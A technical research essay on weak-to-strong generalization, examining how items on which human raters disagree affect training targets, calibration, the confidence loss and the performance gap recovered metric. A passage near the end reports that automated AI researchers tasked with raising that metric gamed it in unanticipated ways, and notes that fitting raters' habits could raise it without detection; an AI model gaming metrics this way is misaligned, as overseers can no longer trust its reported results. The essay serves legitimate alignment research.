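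Training the student to match the human split also carries some risk. It rewards the student for predicting people, and the student might do the same on hard items, where it shouldn't. A sensible precaution is to ask a different question on contested items, such as "What proportion of raters would call this wrong?" This question has a right answer, and predicting people is a legitimate way to find it. The student can then keep questions about the world separate from questions about opinion. This suggestion follows from the argument, but it would need testing.

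The work on latent knowledge does not provide a target for the cake item. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening, and they think research on the problem should mostly ignore borderline cases. They hope AI systems can keep people safe without answering borderline questions, which would leave people time to settle them later. That may be a reasonable way to plan for powerful AI, but it doesn't help someone whose test set already contains moral judgments and preferences between replies.

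### Scores for the four responses

Suppose the gold label for the cake item comes from one rater picked at random, so it is "yes" with probability 0.7. The experimenter could score the student by accuracy, squared error or log loss. Accuracy is the probability that the student's favored answer matches the gold label. Squared error is the squared difference between the student's probability of "yes" and the gold label, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the gold label. Lower is better for squared error and log loss.

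| Response | Probability of "yes" | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Sharpen | 0.99 | 70% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Soften | 0.50 | 50% (by coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Override | 0.10 | 30% | 0.57 | 1.64 |

A student that reproduces an answer of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Any other answer q has an expected error of 0.21 + (q − 0.70)², so no student can expect to get below 0.21 on this item.

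The reproducing and sharpening students have the same accuracy because both answer "yes", so an experimenter who reports only accuracy cannot tell whether the student recognized the dispute. The other two scores differ. When the random rater says "no", the sharpening student has a log loss of 4.61 and the reproducing student 1.20. The sharpening student does worse than a coin toss on both of those scores, despite being 20 points more accurate.

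A student that sides with the minority always has lower expected accuracy than one that sides with the majority, whether it has an excellent argument or has misread the question. Squared error and log loss don't fix this, since a student gets the best expected score on both by matching the human split. An experimenter who uses them has already decided that the student should predict raters' labels.

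Using a majority vote as the gold label changes the student's best answer. If 70% of raters would label an item "yes", the majority of five random raters will be "yes" 84% of the time, so the student minimizes its expected squared error and log loss by answering 0.84. The best answer approaches 1 as the panel grows. Majority-vote labels therefore reward some sharpening, even under scores that punish overconfidence.

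Now suppose the weak supervisor gives the same item 0.95. Reproducing this overconfident label has a squared error of 0.27 and a log loss of 0.93. Softening it to 0.70 lowers the squared error to 0.21 and the log loss to 0.61, and even softening it to 0.50 is better than reproducing it. Accuracy is 70% whether the student answers 0.70, 0.95 or 0.99.

If the aim is to predict raters, the right target was 0.70 in both cases, and only the weak label changed. A student given a weak label of 0.55 would have to sharpen it to reach 0.70, and a student given 0.30 would have to override it. A general rule that students should soften or sharpen on contested items therefore makes little sense. The experimenter should choose the target first and then check how far the weak label is from it.

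### A rule for choosing the target

The target depends on how the student's answers will be used and why the raters disagree. The simplest use is predicting raters' answers, for instance to try out a survey. The target is then the split in the raters' answers, whatever its cause. For other uses, the experimenter needs to know why the raters disagree, and their written explanations are the best place to look.

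Some disputes come from missing context. A rater who writes "it depends whether they share food" is naming a detail the cake item leaves out. Suppose 10% of people would call the act wrong if the roommates share food, and 90% would if they don't. If a quarter of the raters assume sharing and the rest assume the opposite, the overall split is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%. The 70–30 split then comes mostly from what people assumed. Once the item says whether the roommates share food, the share of people who call the act wrong is either 10% or 90%, so a student that starts from a weak label of 0.70 should override the label in the first case and sharpen it in the second.

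This kind of dispute seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagreed about chatbot replies in two datasets and traced 20% of the disagreements in one and 22% in the other to underspecified requests. The purpose of a question is also part of its context. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit fitted a description or broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than that the relevant features were present. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that added context does not always settle a dispute.

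Other disputes come from a vague criterion, as when raters disagree about whether "wrong" includes bad manners. To test whether a written criterion helps, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who gave their personal view agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, while those given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. If every post had the same split, those figures would mean splits of about 85–15 and 97–3. A short definition of hate speech alone did not help, as agreement in that group was 73%. The detailed guidelines didn't necessarily change anyone's mind about hate speech, because they told people to set their own views aside.

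If people still disagree once they share the same context and criterion, the dispute is about values or an unsettled fact. For example, one rater may think property matters most while another thinks waste is worse, or the evidence on a factual question may be mixed. An item may have more than one source of disagreement. It is best to address differences in context and criterion first, because the experimenter can often resolve them by rewriting the item and having people rate it again.

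The following table gives a target for each source of dispute and each of the remaining uses.

| Source of dispute | Forced decision | Advice | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Answer for the likeliest context | Ask, or answer for each context | Block if a harmful context is likely enough |
| Vague criterion | Apply a written criterion | Explain how the answer depends on the criterion | Apply a written policy |
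| Differing values | Follow a stated voting rule | List the reasonable answers and the support for each | Block if enough people object |
| Unsettled fact | Take the side that the evidence favors | Give a probability and the evidence | Block if harm is likely enough |

In a forced decision, the system has to do one thing or the other, such as accept or reject an application. The student can still give a probability, such as 0.70, and a separate rule can turn it into "yes". This keeps a record of the dispute for anyone who wants to change the rule.

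The answers recommended in the table for advice may score poorly on common evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and in doing so unfairly penalize chatbots that ask what the user meant. An experimenter who wants a student to ask about missing context should therefore check that the scoring method gives credit for asking.

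A safety filter shows why the student's probability matters. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters call a reply about week-long fasting harmful, and that letting a harmful reply through is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The filter should then block any reply with a probability of harm above 0.20. If the student outputs 0.30, the filter blocks the reply even though most raters think it is fine, but if the student sharpens that to 0.01, the filter lets it through. The filter can act on the minority's view as long as the student reproduces the split accurately.

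This rule rests partly on value judgments that no experiment can settle, including the four-to-one figure and the use of the proportion of objectors as if it were a probability of harm, which gives every rater's view equal weight. Fleisig and colleagues place such choices on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". They consider it unreasonable to use labelers without medical training on a medical task, but think everyone's view matters when a community sets its own norms. Most moral items fall between these, and an experimenter who defaults to a majority vote has chosen a point on the spectrum without saying so.

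Writing a criterion also involves value judgments, such as whether "wrong" covers bad manners. Deciding how much support an answer needs to be listed as reasonable is another value judgment. The view of the 30% who defend Dana would be listed with a cutoff of 20% but not with one of 40%. Classifying a disagreement as "differing values" or "unsettled fact" can also be controversial. People who disagree about whether animals suffer in captivity may be arguing about biology or about what counts as suffering, and the student should follow the evidence only on the biological question.

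## What training does to the student's answers on contested items

After choosing a target for contested items, researchers still have to train the student to reach it, and the usual training choices lead to quite different answers. They can train the student on the supervisor's probabilities or on its single answers. They can also drop the items the supervisor is unsure of, or add a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak label.

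Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on the earlier haircut question, "Was it wrong to tell a friend that you love a haircut you dislike?" One student currently answers 0.52 and another 0.48. The table shows each student's training target, which is the answer that would minimize its training loss on this item.

| Training choice | Target for the student at 0.52 | Target for the student at 0.48 | Response if it reaches the target |
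|---|---|---|---|
| Soft weak label | 0.55 | 0.55 | Reproduce |
| Hard weak label | 1 | 1 | Sharpen |
| Dropping the item | None | None | Depends on the other items |
| Confidence loss | 0.89 | 0.14 | Sharpen or override |

A student may not reach its target. Burns and colleagues went through the training data only twice in their language experiments, and that data did not include the test items. A student's answer to a contested test question therefore depends on what it has learned from similar training questions.

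### Soft weak labels

With soft labels, the student minimizes cross-entropy. On the haircut question this is −0.55 ln f − 0.45 ln(1 − f), where f is the student's probability of "yes". The minimum is at f = 0.55, so a student that reaches it reproduces the label. Burns and colleagues would expect such perfect imitation with unlimited training data.

The students did not fit their supervisors' labels perfectly. Their rate of agreement with the supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Students could also copy more errors as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping when the student did best against the gold labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. An experimenter without gold labels cannot choose this stopping point.

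These findings are hard to apply to contested items because an "error" here is any departure from the gold label. If the haircut question gets the gold label "yes" by a three-to-two vote, a supervisor that answers 0.45 has made an error, and a student that answers 0.55 has avoided copying it.

EleutherAI suggests that students improve on their supervisors because, although the training data favor the supervisor's habits, pretraining has already given the student a stronger leaning toward the right answer. This makes sense for a hard item like 3,599. On the haircut question, pretraining might instead favor whichever opinion was more common in the text the student read, and the student would then drift from the supervisor's view toward the common one. This is speculation, but the drift would look the same as weak-to-strong generalization if the gold label happened to match the common opinion.

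### Calibration after training on soft labels

A student that reproduces its supervisor's probabilities also takes on its supervisor's calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for labels from weak models. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often the gold label agrees. For yes/no questions, their theorem implies that

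|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average disagreement between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 when they are identical).

The bound is informative only if the student stays close to the weak labels. If the supervisor always answers 0.55 and the student always answers 0.62, d is about 0.01 and their calibration errors can differ by at most 0.10. If the student instead answers 0.89, as it would under the confidence loss, d is about 0.36 and the bound rises to 0.55, which hardly constrains the student's calibration error.

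Yao and colleagues also tested two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on picking the preferred reply from pairs in a harmlessness dataset, with 4,000 pairs for each stage of the experiment. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor got larger, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Training students for more passes over the data improved their calibration but lowered their accuracy, and both moved toward the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 90.95%.

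Good calibration on a whole test set can hide serious overconfidence on its contested items. Suppose that 10% of the items are contested, that the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.89 on all of them, and that the gold label is "yes" for only 55%. This adds at most 0.034 to the student's overall calibration error. The smallest supervisors in these experiments had calibration errors of 0.042 and 0.049, so an experimenter would not recognize an extra 0.034 as a problem with one item in ten. Experimenters have to measure calibration on the contested items separately to find out whether the student reproduces the supervisor's uncertainty.

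### Hard weak labels

Hard labels turn the supervisor's 0.55 into a "yes", so the target becomes 1. But the effect on a group of contested items depends on how much the supervisor's probabilities vary. Suppose the student can't tell apart 100 questions like the haircut one. If the supervisor gives each of them 0.55, all 100 hard labels are "yes" and the student learns to answer 1. If the supervisor's probabilities are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.65, about 75 of the labels are "yes" and 25 are "no", so the student learns to answer 0.75. With soft labels, it would learn to answer 0.55 in both cases.

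The experimenter can also make hard labels by drawing them at random, labeling the item "yes" with probability 0.55 and "no" otherwise, and drawing again on each pass through the data. A student at 0.52 then gets an upward push of 0.48 from each "yes" and a downward push of 0.52 from each "no". The average push is 0.55 × 0.48 − 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.03 upward, the same as from the soft label. Random drawing therefore favors reproduction rather than the sharpening that rounding favors.

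The best test of this comparison used labels from people rather than weak models. *Same Target, Different Basins* trained image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. The table shows the results using all the human labels. Log loss measures how well the classifier predicted how people's labels were split, and lower is better.

| Labels | Log loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
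|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (the human split) | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Hard, drawn again on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 |
| Hard, majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 |

Training on majority votes barely changes the classifier's accuracy but makes it much worse at predicting how people divide. Redrawing the labels during training also matters, since log loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546 when the researchers kept each drawn label for five passes, and to 0.669 when they kept it for fifty. An experimenter who draws one hard label per item and keeps it throughout will therefore probably lose some of the benefit, at least in long training runs like these, which had 200 passes.

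The findings warrant caution because most of the disagreement in this dataset probably comes from images that are hard for people to classify, unlike disagreement over moral questions. A blurry photograph of a cat has a right answer even if half the raters say "dog". The study also used a single dataset and a single kind of classifier.

### Majority labels at different levels of disagreement

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to contested items in *SHALA-LLM*, again with human labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on ChaosNLI, the collection of passage-and-statement items with 100 ratings each. The model writes out a probability for each of the three labels. In one version, the reward was the probability the model gave the majority label. In the SHALA-LLM version, the reward depended on how closely the model's probabilities matched the human split.

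| Training | Accuracy against the majority label | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| Majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 |
| Human split (SHALA-LLM) | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its answers further from the human split, as one would expect if it learned to sharpen its predictions. SHALA-LLM improved on both measures, although its distance from the human split, 0.181, is still well above the 0.06 to 0.07 between two groups of 100 people.

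Training on majority labels did most of its harm on items where people disagreed. Wu and colleagues sorted the items into low, medium and high ambiguity by the entropy of the human labels, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the three labels are equally common. On a measure of overlap where 1 means that the model matches people exactly, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.970 on low-ambiguity items. On high-ambiguity items, training lowered its score from 0.844 to 0.693. SHALA-LLM's overlap did not decline significantly as ambiguity increased, but its F1 score, which measures how well a model predicts the majority label, fell by 32% from low to high ambiguity, compared with 40% for majority-label training.

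An item whose votes split evenly between two of the three labels has an entropy of 0.63, which is below the 0.66 cutoff for high ambiguity. Many thoroughly contested items are therefore in the medium group. High-ambiguity items have some votes for all three labels, which could mean that raters are confused as well as divided.

SHALA-LLM also multiplies each reward by the item's entropy to make disputed items count for more. This probably has little effect. The model writes several answers to each item, and the training method compares their rewards after dividing by how much the rewards vary on that item. The multiplier is the same for every answer to an item, so the division removes nearly all of it. The exception is unanimous items, where the reward is always zero and the model learns nothing. Accuracy was 76.8% with the multiplier and 73.6% without it, but these are single runs on roughly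 620 test items, so the three-point difference could easily be chance.

An example in the paper shows that a model can spread its probability across several labels without matching how people answered. On one item, 45% of raters chose "entailment", 17% "neutral" and 38% "contradiction". The untrained model gave "contradiction" a probability of 1. After SHALA-LLM training, it gave "contradiction" 0.30 and "neutral", the label raters chose least, 0.50.

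An experimenter with only weak labels cannot train this way, because SHALA-LLM needs the human split for every training item. The results suggest that rounding weak labels would hurt the student's answers on contested items for the same reason that majority votes do. However, neither of these studies used labels from a weak model.

### Dropping items the supervisor is unsure of

Dropping items with weak labels near 0.5 would keep some disputes out of training, but it would also lose hard items and miss some contested ones, as sorting test items by the supervisor's confidence does. The test set would still contain contested items, and the student would have to answer them after seeing only confident labels. With the same training loss, it might answer them confidently too, or it might place them between the clear "yes" and clear "no" items it has seen and answer near 0.5.

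The benefit for accuracy is also small. Burns and colleagues kept only the items on which the supervisor was most confident, 5% to 20% of each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped being useful once they reached 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, found a better filter. They trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether that model's answer matched the gold label. After training the network on MMLU, they used it to score weak labels on five other multiple-choice datasets, including SciQ and Social IQa, and kept the labels with the highest scores. The table shows their results averaged over eight students with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

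| Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 71.8% |
| Weak labels with high confidence | 71.9% |
| Weak labels with high confidence after five worked examples | 73.4% |
| Weak labels with high trust scores | 74.2% |
| Gold labels | 74.3% |

Plain confidence was hardly better than choosing at random. Confidence became more useful when the supervisor was first given five worked examples, and the trust scores did nearly as well as gold labels.

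A trust score predicts agreement with the gold label, so its effect on contested items depends on how that label was chosen. If raters are evenly divided and the gold label is one rater's choice, no filter can predict it reliably, and a good filter should give the item a middling score and drop it. If the raters lean one way and the supervisor can predict which, the filter will keep the item with a hard label for the majority's answer. A student trained on the remaining items would learn to sharpen, favoring the majority's answer more strongly than the raters did. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter favors easier items, which probably makes contested ones rarer in training.

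Some methods return the uncertain items to the training set with labels from the strong model. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) first keeps the questions that the weak model answers consistently and fine-tunes the strong model on them. The fine-tuned model then labels the discarded questions, and a further filter removes the labels it is uncertain about. Lang and colleagues have the strong model predict whether it can answer each question correctly. If the prediction is yes, the model trains on its own label. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed version of the weak label.

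Both methods make sense for hard items, where the strong model may be able to answer correctly. On a contested item, they depend on the strong model detecting that there is no agreed answer. A model that consistently labels the haircut lie as wrong would pass a consistency filter, and training would then strengthen that answer whatever label the supervisor gave.

EleutherAI tried two other ways of selecting training items, and neither consistently improved on ordinary training. One dropped the 10% of items on which a simple classifier, fitted to the strong model's activations, disagreed most with the weak label. The other trained the student only on items it was unsure about, which would concentrate training on contested and hard items.

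### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is the training choice most likely to produce overrides. In the version that Burns and colleagues used, it replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student prediction

The rounded prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above the median for the current training batch, and 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α increases from 0 to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

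Suppose that α is 0.75, the weak label on the haircut question is 0.55 and the batch median is 0.50. The two students then get these targets:

- student at 0.52: 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.89
- student at 0.48: 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.14

The two students' initial answers differ by only 0.04, but their training targets differ by 0.75. Training on the soft label alone would move both answers slightly up toward 0.55. With the confidence loss, one student becomes fairly confident that the lie was wrong and the other fairly confident that it wasn't, although neither leaned strongly either way before training.

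The same arithmetic works well on a hard item. If the supervisor gives "3,599 is prime" a probability of 0.55 and the student gives it 0.10, the target is 0.14, and the student can keep its correct answer. But because of rounding, a student at 0.48 would get the same target, even though it is almost undecided and the student at 0.10 may have found the factors.

When α is 0.75, no target can lie between 0.25 and 0.75, because the rounded prediction contributes either 0 or 0.75 and the weak label adds at most 0.25. Even if the supervisor's label for the cake item matches the human split of 0.70 exactly, the target is 0.93 or 0.18. With α at 0.5, it is 0.85 or 0.35. An item could stay near the middle if the student's prediction landed above the median in some batches and below it in others. But this balance is unlikely to last, because a student that drifts slightly upward on the item will land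 above the median more often, which pushes its prediction further up.

### The effect of the median rule

Using the median as the threshold rounds half of the student's predictions in every batch to each side, whatever their values. Suppose the predictions for a batch of four items are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. The median is 0.70, so the last two round to 0. If the item at 0.60 has a weak label of 0.55, its target is 0.14, even though the student's prediction and the weak label are both above 0.5.

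Burns and colleagues used this rule because they had balanced their datasets so that half the gold labels were "yes". They found that the rule made little difference in most cases and helped significantly in a few. They say experimenters with unbalanced data should work out the proportion from the weak labels instead of using one half.

In a balanced dataset, a random batch of 32 items, the size used for the language tasks, has exactly 16 with the gold label "yes" only 14% of the time. Even if the student ranked every "yes" item above every "no" item, the median rule would put about two of the 32 on the wrong side on average. These would be the items nearest the middle of its ranking, where contested items are likely to be.

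Removing the rounding avoids these jumps but creates a different problem. EleutherAI tested a version that uses the student's unrounded prediction, which amounts to penalizing uncertainty. If α is 0.5 and the weak label is 0.55, training on the haircut question alone would take both students to about 0.76, whereas with rounding they would end at 0.78 and 0.28. The unrounded version therefore doesn't let a student's slight leaning override the weak label. However, it would also raise the probability of "3,599 is prime" to 0.76 for the student that had correctly given it 0.10. In EleutherAI's experiments, this version did not convincingly improve on ordinary training.

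### How much the confidence loss helps

The confidence loss produced the largest improvement that Burns and colleagues (2023) reported on language tasks. It raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes.

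The confidence loss has a less clear advantage in open models that are closer in size. EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the original results, where the loss had little effect at about this size difference. Automated researchers have since found methods that recover far more of the gap on human preference data.

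Burns and colleagues report no separate score for contested items, so we don't know how the confidence loss affected them. On evenly split items, sharpening and overriding have the same expected accuracy. The loss could therefore have greatly improved the answers to hard items while making the answers to contested ones arbitrary, and the median PGR would be about the same as if the contested answers hadn't changed.

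### Confidence on political claims

The closest published test of whether models stay uncertain on contested items uses a mix of math solutions and political claims, which Canavan and colleagues built in February 2026. They tested unsupervised methods, which use no labels, and easy-to-hard methods, which use labels only from a much easier task. They did not test weak-to-strong fine-tuning.

Each math problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers had a language model edit political statements typical of American liberals or conservatives to contain only claims that nobody could objectively judge right or wrong, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, then gave each solution or claim a truth score. Ideally, the political claims would get intermediate scores.

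The researchers used two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gets 0.5. The second, relative confidence, compares how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of item:

relative confidence = ½ V(math) / [½ V(math) + ½ V(political) + ¼ (difference between the two average scores)²]

Here V is the variance of the scores. Suppose a method scores correct math solutions 0.95 and incorrect ones 0.05. If it scores every political claim 0.50, its relative confidence is 100%. If it scores half of the political claims 0.95 and the other half 0.05, it is as confident about politics as about math, and its relative confidence is 50%.

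Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, so they could often distinguish correct arithmetic from incorrect. But every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, meaning it was nearly as confident about claims with no agreed answer as it was about the math. In the example, a relative confidence of 60% would mean political scores of about 0.87 and 0.13.

One unsupervised method mostly separated the math from the politics rather than true claims from false ones. Another had the model label some examples, put those labels in its own prompt and label the examples again. It did well on the math but was overconfident about the political claims. Like the confidence loss, this method uses the model's earlier guesses as evidence for its later ones.

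A probe trained on correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for the politics did much better, so the model's activations contain enough information to distinguish the two. This may be a modest result, because a probe can succeed by recognizing that a text is about politics. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic for this reason. A test set in which clear and contested moral questions look alike would be harder.

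Relative confidence is also an imperfect measure. A method that gave every political claim 0.95 would be one-sided, but it would still get 67% in the example because its political scores would not vary. An experimenter who uses the measure should also look at the scores themselves.

Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they tested. The arithmetic gives some reason to expect a similar result. Suppose a supervisor labels the math solutions 0.95 or 0.05 and every political claim 0.50. A student that reproduced these labels would have a relative confidence of 100%. With the confidence loss and α at 0.75, the targets would be about 0.99 or 0.01 for the math and 0.88 or 0.13 for the political claims. A student that reached them would have a relative confidence of 63%.

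## How contested items change the performance gap recovered

Because contested items count toward PGR like any others, training that sharpens or overrides a student's answers to them can raise or lower its PGR even if the student's knowledge stays the same. The change depends on how many contested items the test set has and on whether their gold labels follow patterns that only some of the three models have learned.

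### Separating the contested items from the rest

Let q be the proportion of contested items in a test set, and assume that the gold labels of all the other items are correct. Capital letters stand for accuracy on those other items: W for the weak supervisor, S for the student and C for the strong ceiling. Small letters, w, s and c, stand for the same models' accuracy on the contested items. Each model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so

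measured PGR = [(1 − q)(S − W) + q(s − w)] / [(1 − q)(C − W) + q(c − w)]

The experimenter would rather know the PGR on the other items alone, (S − W) / (C − W), because a higher score on those items means that a model knows more. If we call this the true PGR, some algebra gives the bias:

measured PGR − true PGR = q × [(s − w) − true PGR × (c − w)] / measured gap

The measured gap is the ceiling's overall accuracy minus the weak supervisor's. If the ceiling beats the weak supervisor on both contested and uncontested items, contested items raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) when the student recovers a larger share of the gap on them than on uncontested items, and lower it when the student recovers a smaller share. Because the measured gap is the denominator of the PGR, the same contested items distort the PGR more when the weak supervisor and the ceiling have similar accuracy.

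### Three cases with the same true PGR

In the following cases, 20% of the items are contested. On the other items, the weak supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.85 and the ceiling 0.95, so the true PGR is always 0.60.

| Case | w, s, c | Overall accuracy (weak, student, ceiling) | Measured gap | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model can predict the gold labels | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
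| Models trained on gold labels learn the raters' habits | 0.60, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.68, 0.78, 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| The student and the ceiling find the majority side | 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.82, 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

In the first case, people are evenly divided and each gold label is one random rater's choice, so all three models score 50% on these items. The numerator and the denominator both shrink by a fifth, which leaves the PGR at 0.60. The estimate becomes less precise, because the gap is now 0.20 instead of 0.25.

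In the second case, people in general are still evenly divided, but the raters who labeled this dataset were not typical. Perhaps they were stricter than most about white lies, so the gold label for questions like the haircut one is usually "yes, it was wrong". The weak supervisor and the ceiling were both trained on these gold labels and learned some of the raters' strictness. The student, which has never seen a gold label, loses to its supervisor on the contested items, and its PGR falls to 0.45 although it does just as well on questions with a right answer. Even if it had copied all of its supervisor's strictness and scored 0.60 on the contested items, its PGR would be only 0.55.

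The third case involves items that split people 70–30, like the cake item, so a model that gives the majority answer scores 70%. The student and the ceiling model have learned from pretraining which opinion is more common, while the weak supervisor's labels are no better than guesses. The PGR rises to 0.67. An experimenter who wants the student to predict raters might count this rise as success, but it doesn't show whether the student can answer hard questions.

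The bias grows with the proportion of contested items:

| Contested items | PGR if gold-trained models learn raters' habits | PGR if student and ceiling find the majority side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A test set with 5% contested items is probably safe when the gap is this wide, but contested items distort the PGR more when the models' accuracies are close. If the three accuracies on the uncontested items were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, the true PGR would again be 0.60. With 20% contested items, however, the measured PGR would be 0.07 in the second case and 0.80 in the third.

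Contested items can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. For example, a student trained by a different method from the one in the second case might score only 0.84 on the other items but 0.60 on the contested ones, where it copies its supervisor. Its true PGR would be 0.56, lower than that of the student in the second case. But its measured PGR would be higher, at 0.51 against 0.45, so an experimenter who chose between the methods by measured PGR would choose the worse one.

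This problem matters more when software chooses the method. Anthropic reports that its automated researchers, tasked with raising PGR, gamed the task in ways the team had not anticipated. It concludes that the bottleneck is now finding metrics that such agents can improve without overfitting to them. A method that fitted raters' habits would raise PGR without breaking any rule, so people checking for cheating would not notice it.

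### Why random label flips cancel

Disagreement among raters doesn't bias PGR by itself. Imagine that a careless clerk flips a proportion e of the yes/no gold labels in a test set, choosing items at random. A model with true accuracy A now gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

The first term, e, is the same for all three models, so it cancels when we subtract one accuracy from another. The factor (1 − 2e) multiplies both the student's gain and the gap, so it cancels when we divide. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracies of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 become 0.66, 0.78 and 0.86, and the PGR is still 0.60. These scores match those in the first case above because deciding 20% of the labels by coin toss flips about half of them.

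The cancellation depends on the flips being unrelated to which items each model gets right. Unlike the clerk, a strict rater flips labels in only one direction. Suppose that the right answer is "no" for half the items, and strict raters have labeled 20% of these "yes". The weak supervisor gets 60% of the "no" items and 80% of the "yes" items right, the student 90% and 80%, and the ceiling 95% of both. Their true accuracies are again 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, but their measured accuracies are 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86, and the PGR is 0.50. All of the student's gains over the weak supervisor were on "no" items, where the labels had become less reliable.

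The formula also covers only flips in the test labels. If the training labels contain the same flips, the ceiling model may learn less, which would change C.

Bias therefore comes from dependence between the models' answers and the quirks of the gold labels. We should expect some dependence, because Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the item, which makes them harder to deal with than uniform noise, and people's judgments presumably do too.

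### Evidence that models learn raters' habits

The clearest demonstration comes from earlier work on labeling words in tweets by part of speech. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) took 1,827 tweets that experts had labeled, changed up to 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned a language model on the result. They then scored the model against test labels with the same kind of noise and again against the clean test labels.

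When the replacement labels were random, accuracy against the clean labels stayed high. But when the replacements came from people who had disagreed with the final labels, accuracy against the clean labels fell steadily as the researchers added more of this noise, while accuracy against the noisy test labels appeared to rise. Someone with only the noisy labels would have thought the model was improving. Chong and colleagues explain that people's errors are correlated with the text, so a model can learn them.

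In weak-to-strong experiments, the same raters also usually supply the gold labels for both training and testing. But parts of speech are less open to dispute than white lies, and most of the replaced labels were probably mistakes.

A second early study suggests that larger models pick up more of these habits. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. It also compared 34 models on ImageNet, a set of photographs, before and after correcting the labels. The overall ranking changed little, but the ranking on the photographs with corrected labels nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, had ranked 1st on those photographs because its predictions matched the wrong labels, and it fell to 29th after the correction. The much smaller ResNet-18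 rose from 34th to 1st.

If larger models generally do this, the ceiling should gain more from label quirks than the weak supervisor, as in the second case above. The reversal may be exaggerated, though. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect labels and suggest corrections, which favors similar models such as ResNet-18. They also left out the 1,488 photographs (of 2,916 with a suspected error) for which reviewers could not settle on a single label, and these are the most like contested items.

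Recent work on language models suggests the same thing. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They scored the same answers from each system, on 4,861 items, against the original labels, an earlier correction, and their own correction, for which three lexicographers had reviewed the suspect items.

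| System | Original labels | Earlier correction | Lexicographers' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, trained for this task | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC, trained for this task | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.5, a general language model | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH led GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the original labels and trailed it by 10.4 on the corrected ones, though neither system's answers changed. A panel built around GPT-5.5 chose which items the lexicographers reviewed, which could favor that model. But Claude Fable 5, released after the panel finished, gained 3.3 points from the final correction, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. ConSeC's gains show that training on gold labels doesn't always make a model repeat their mistakes.

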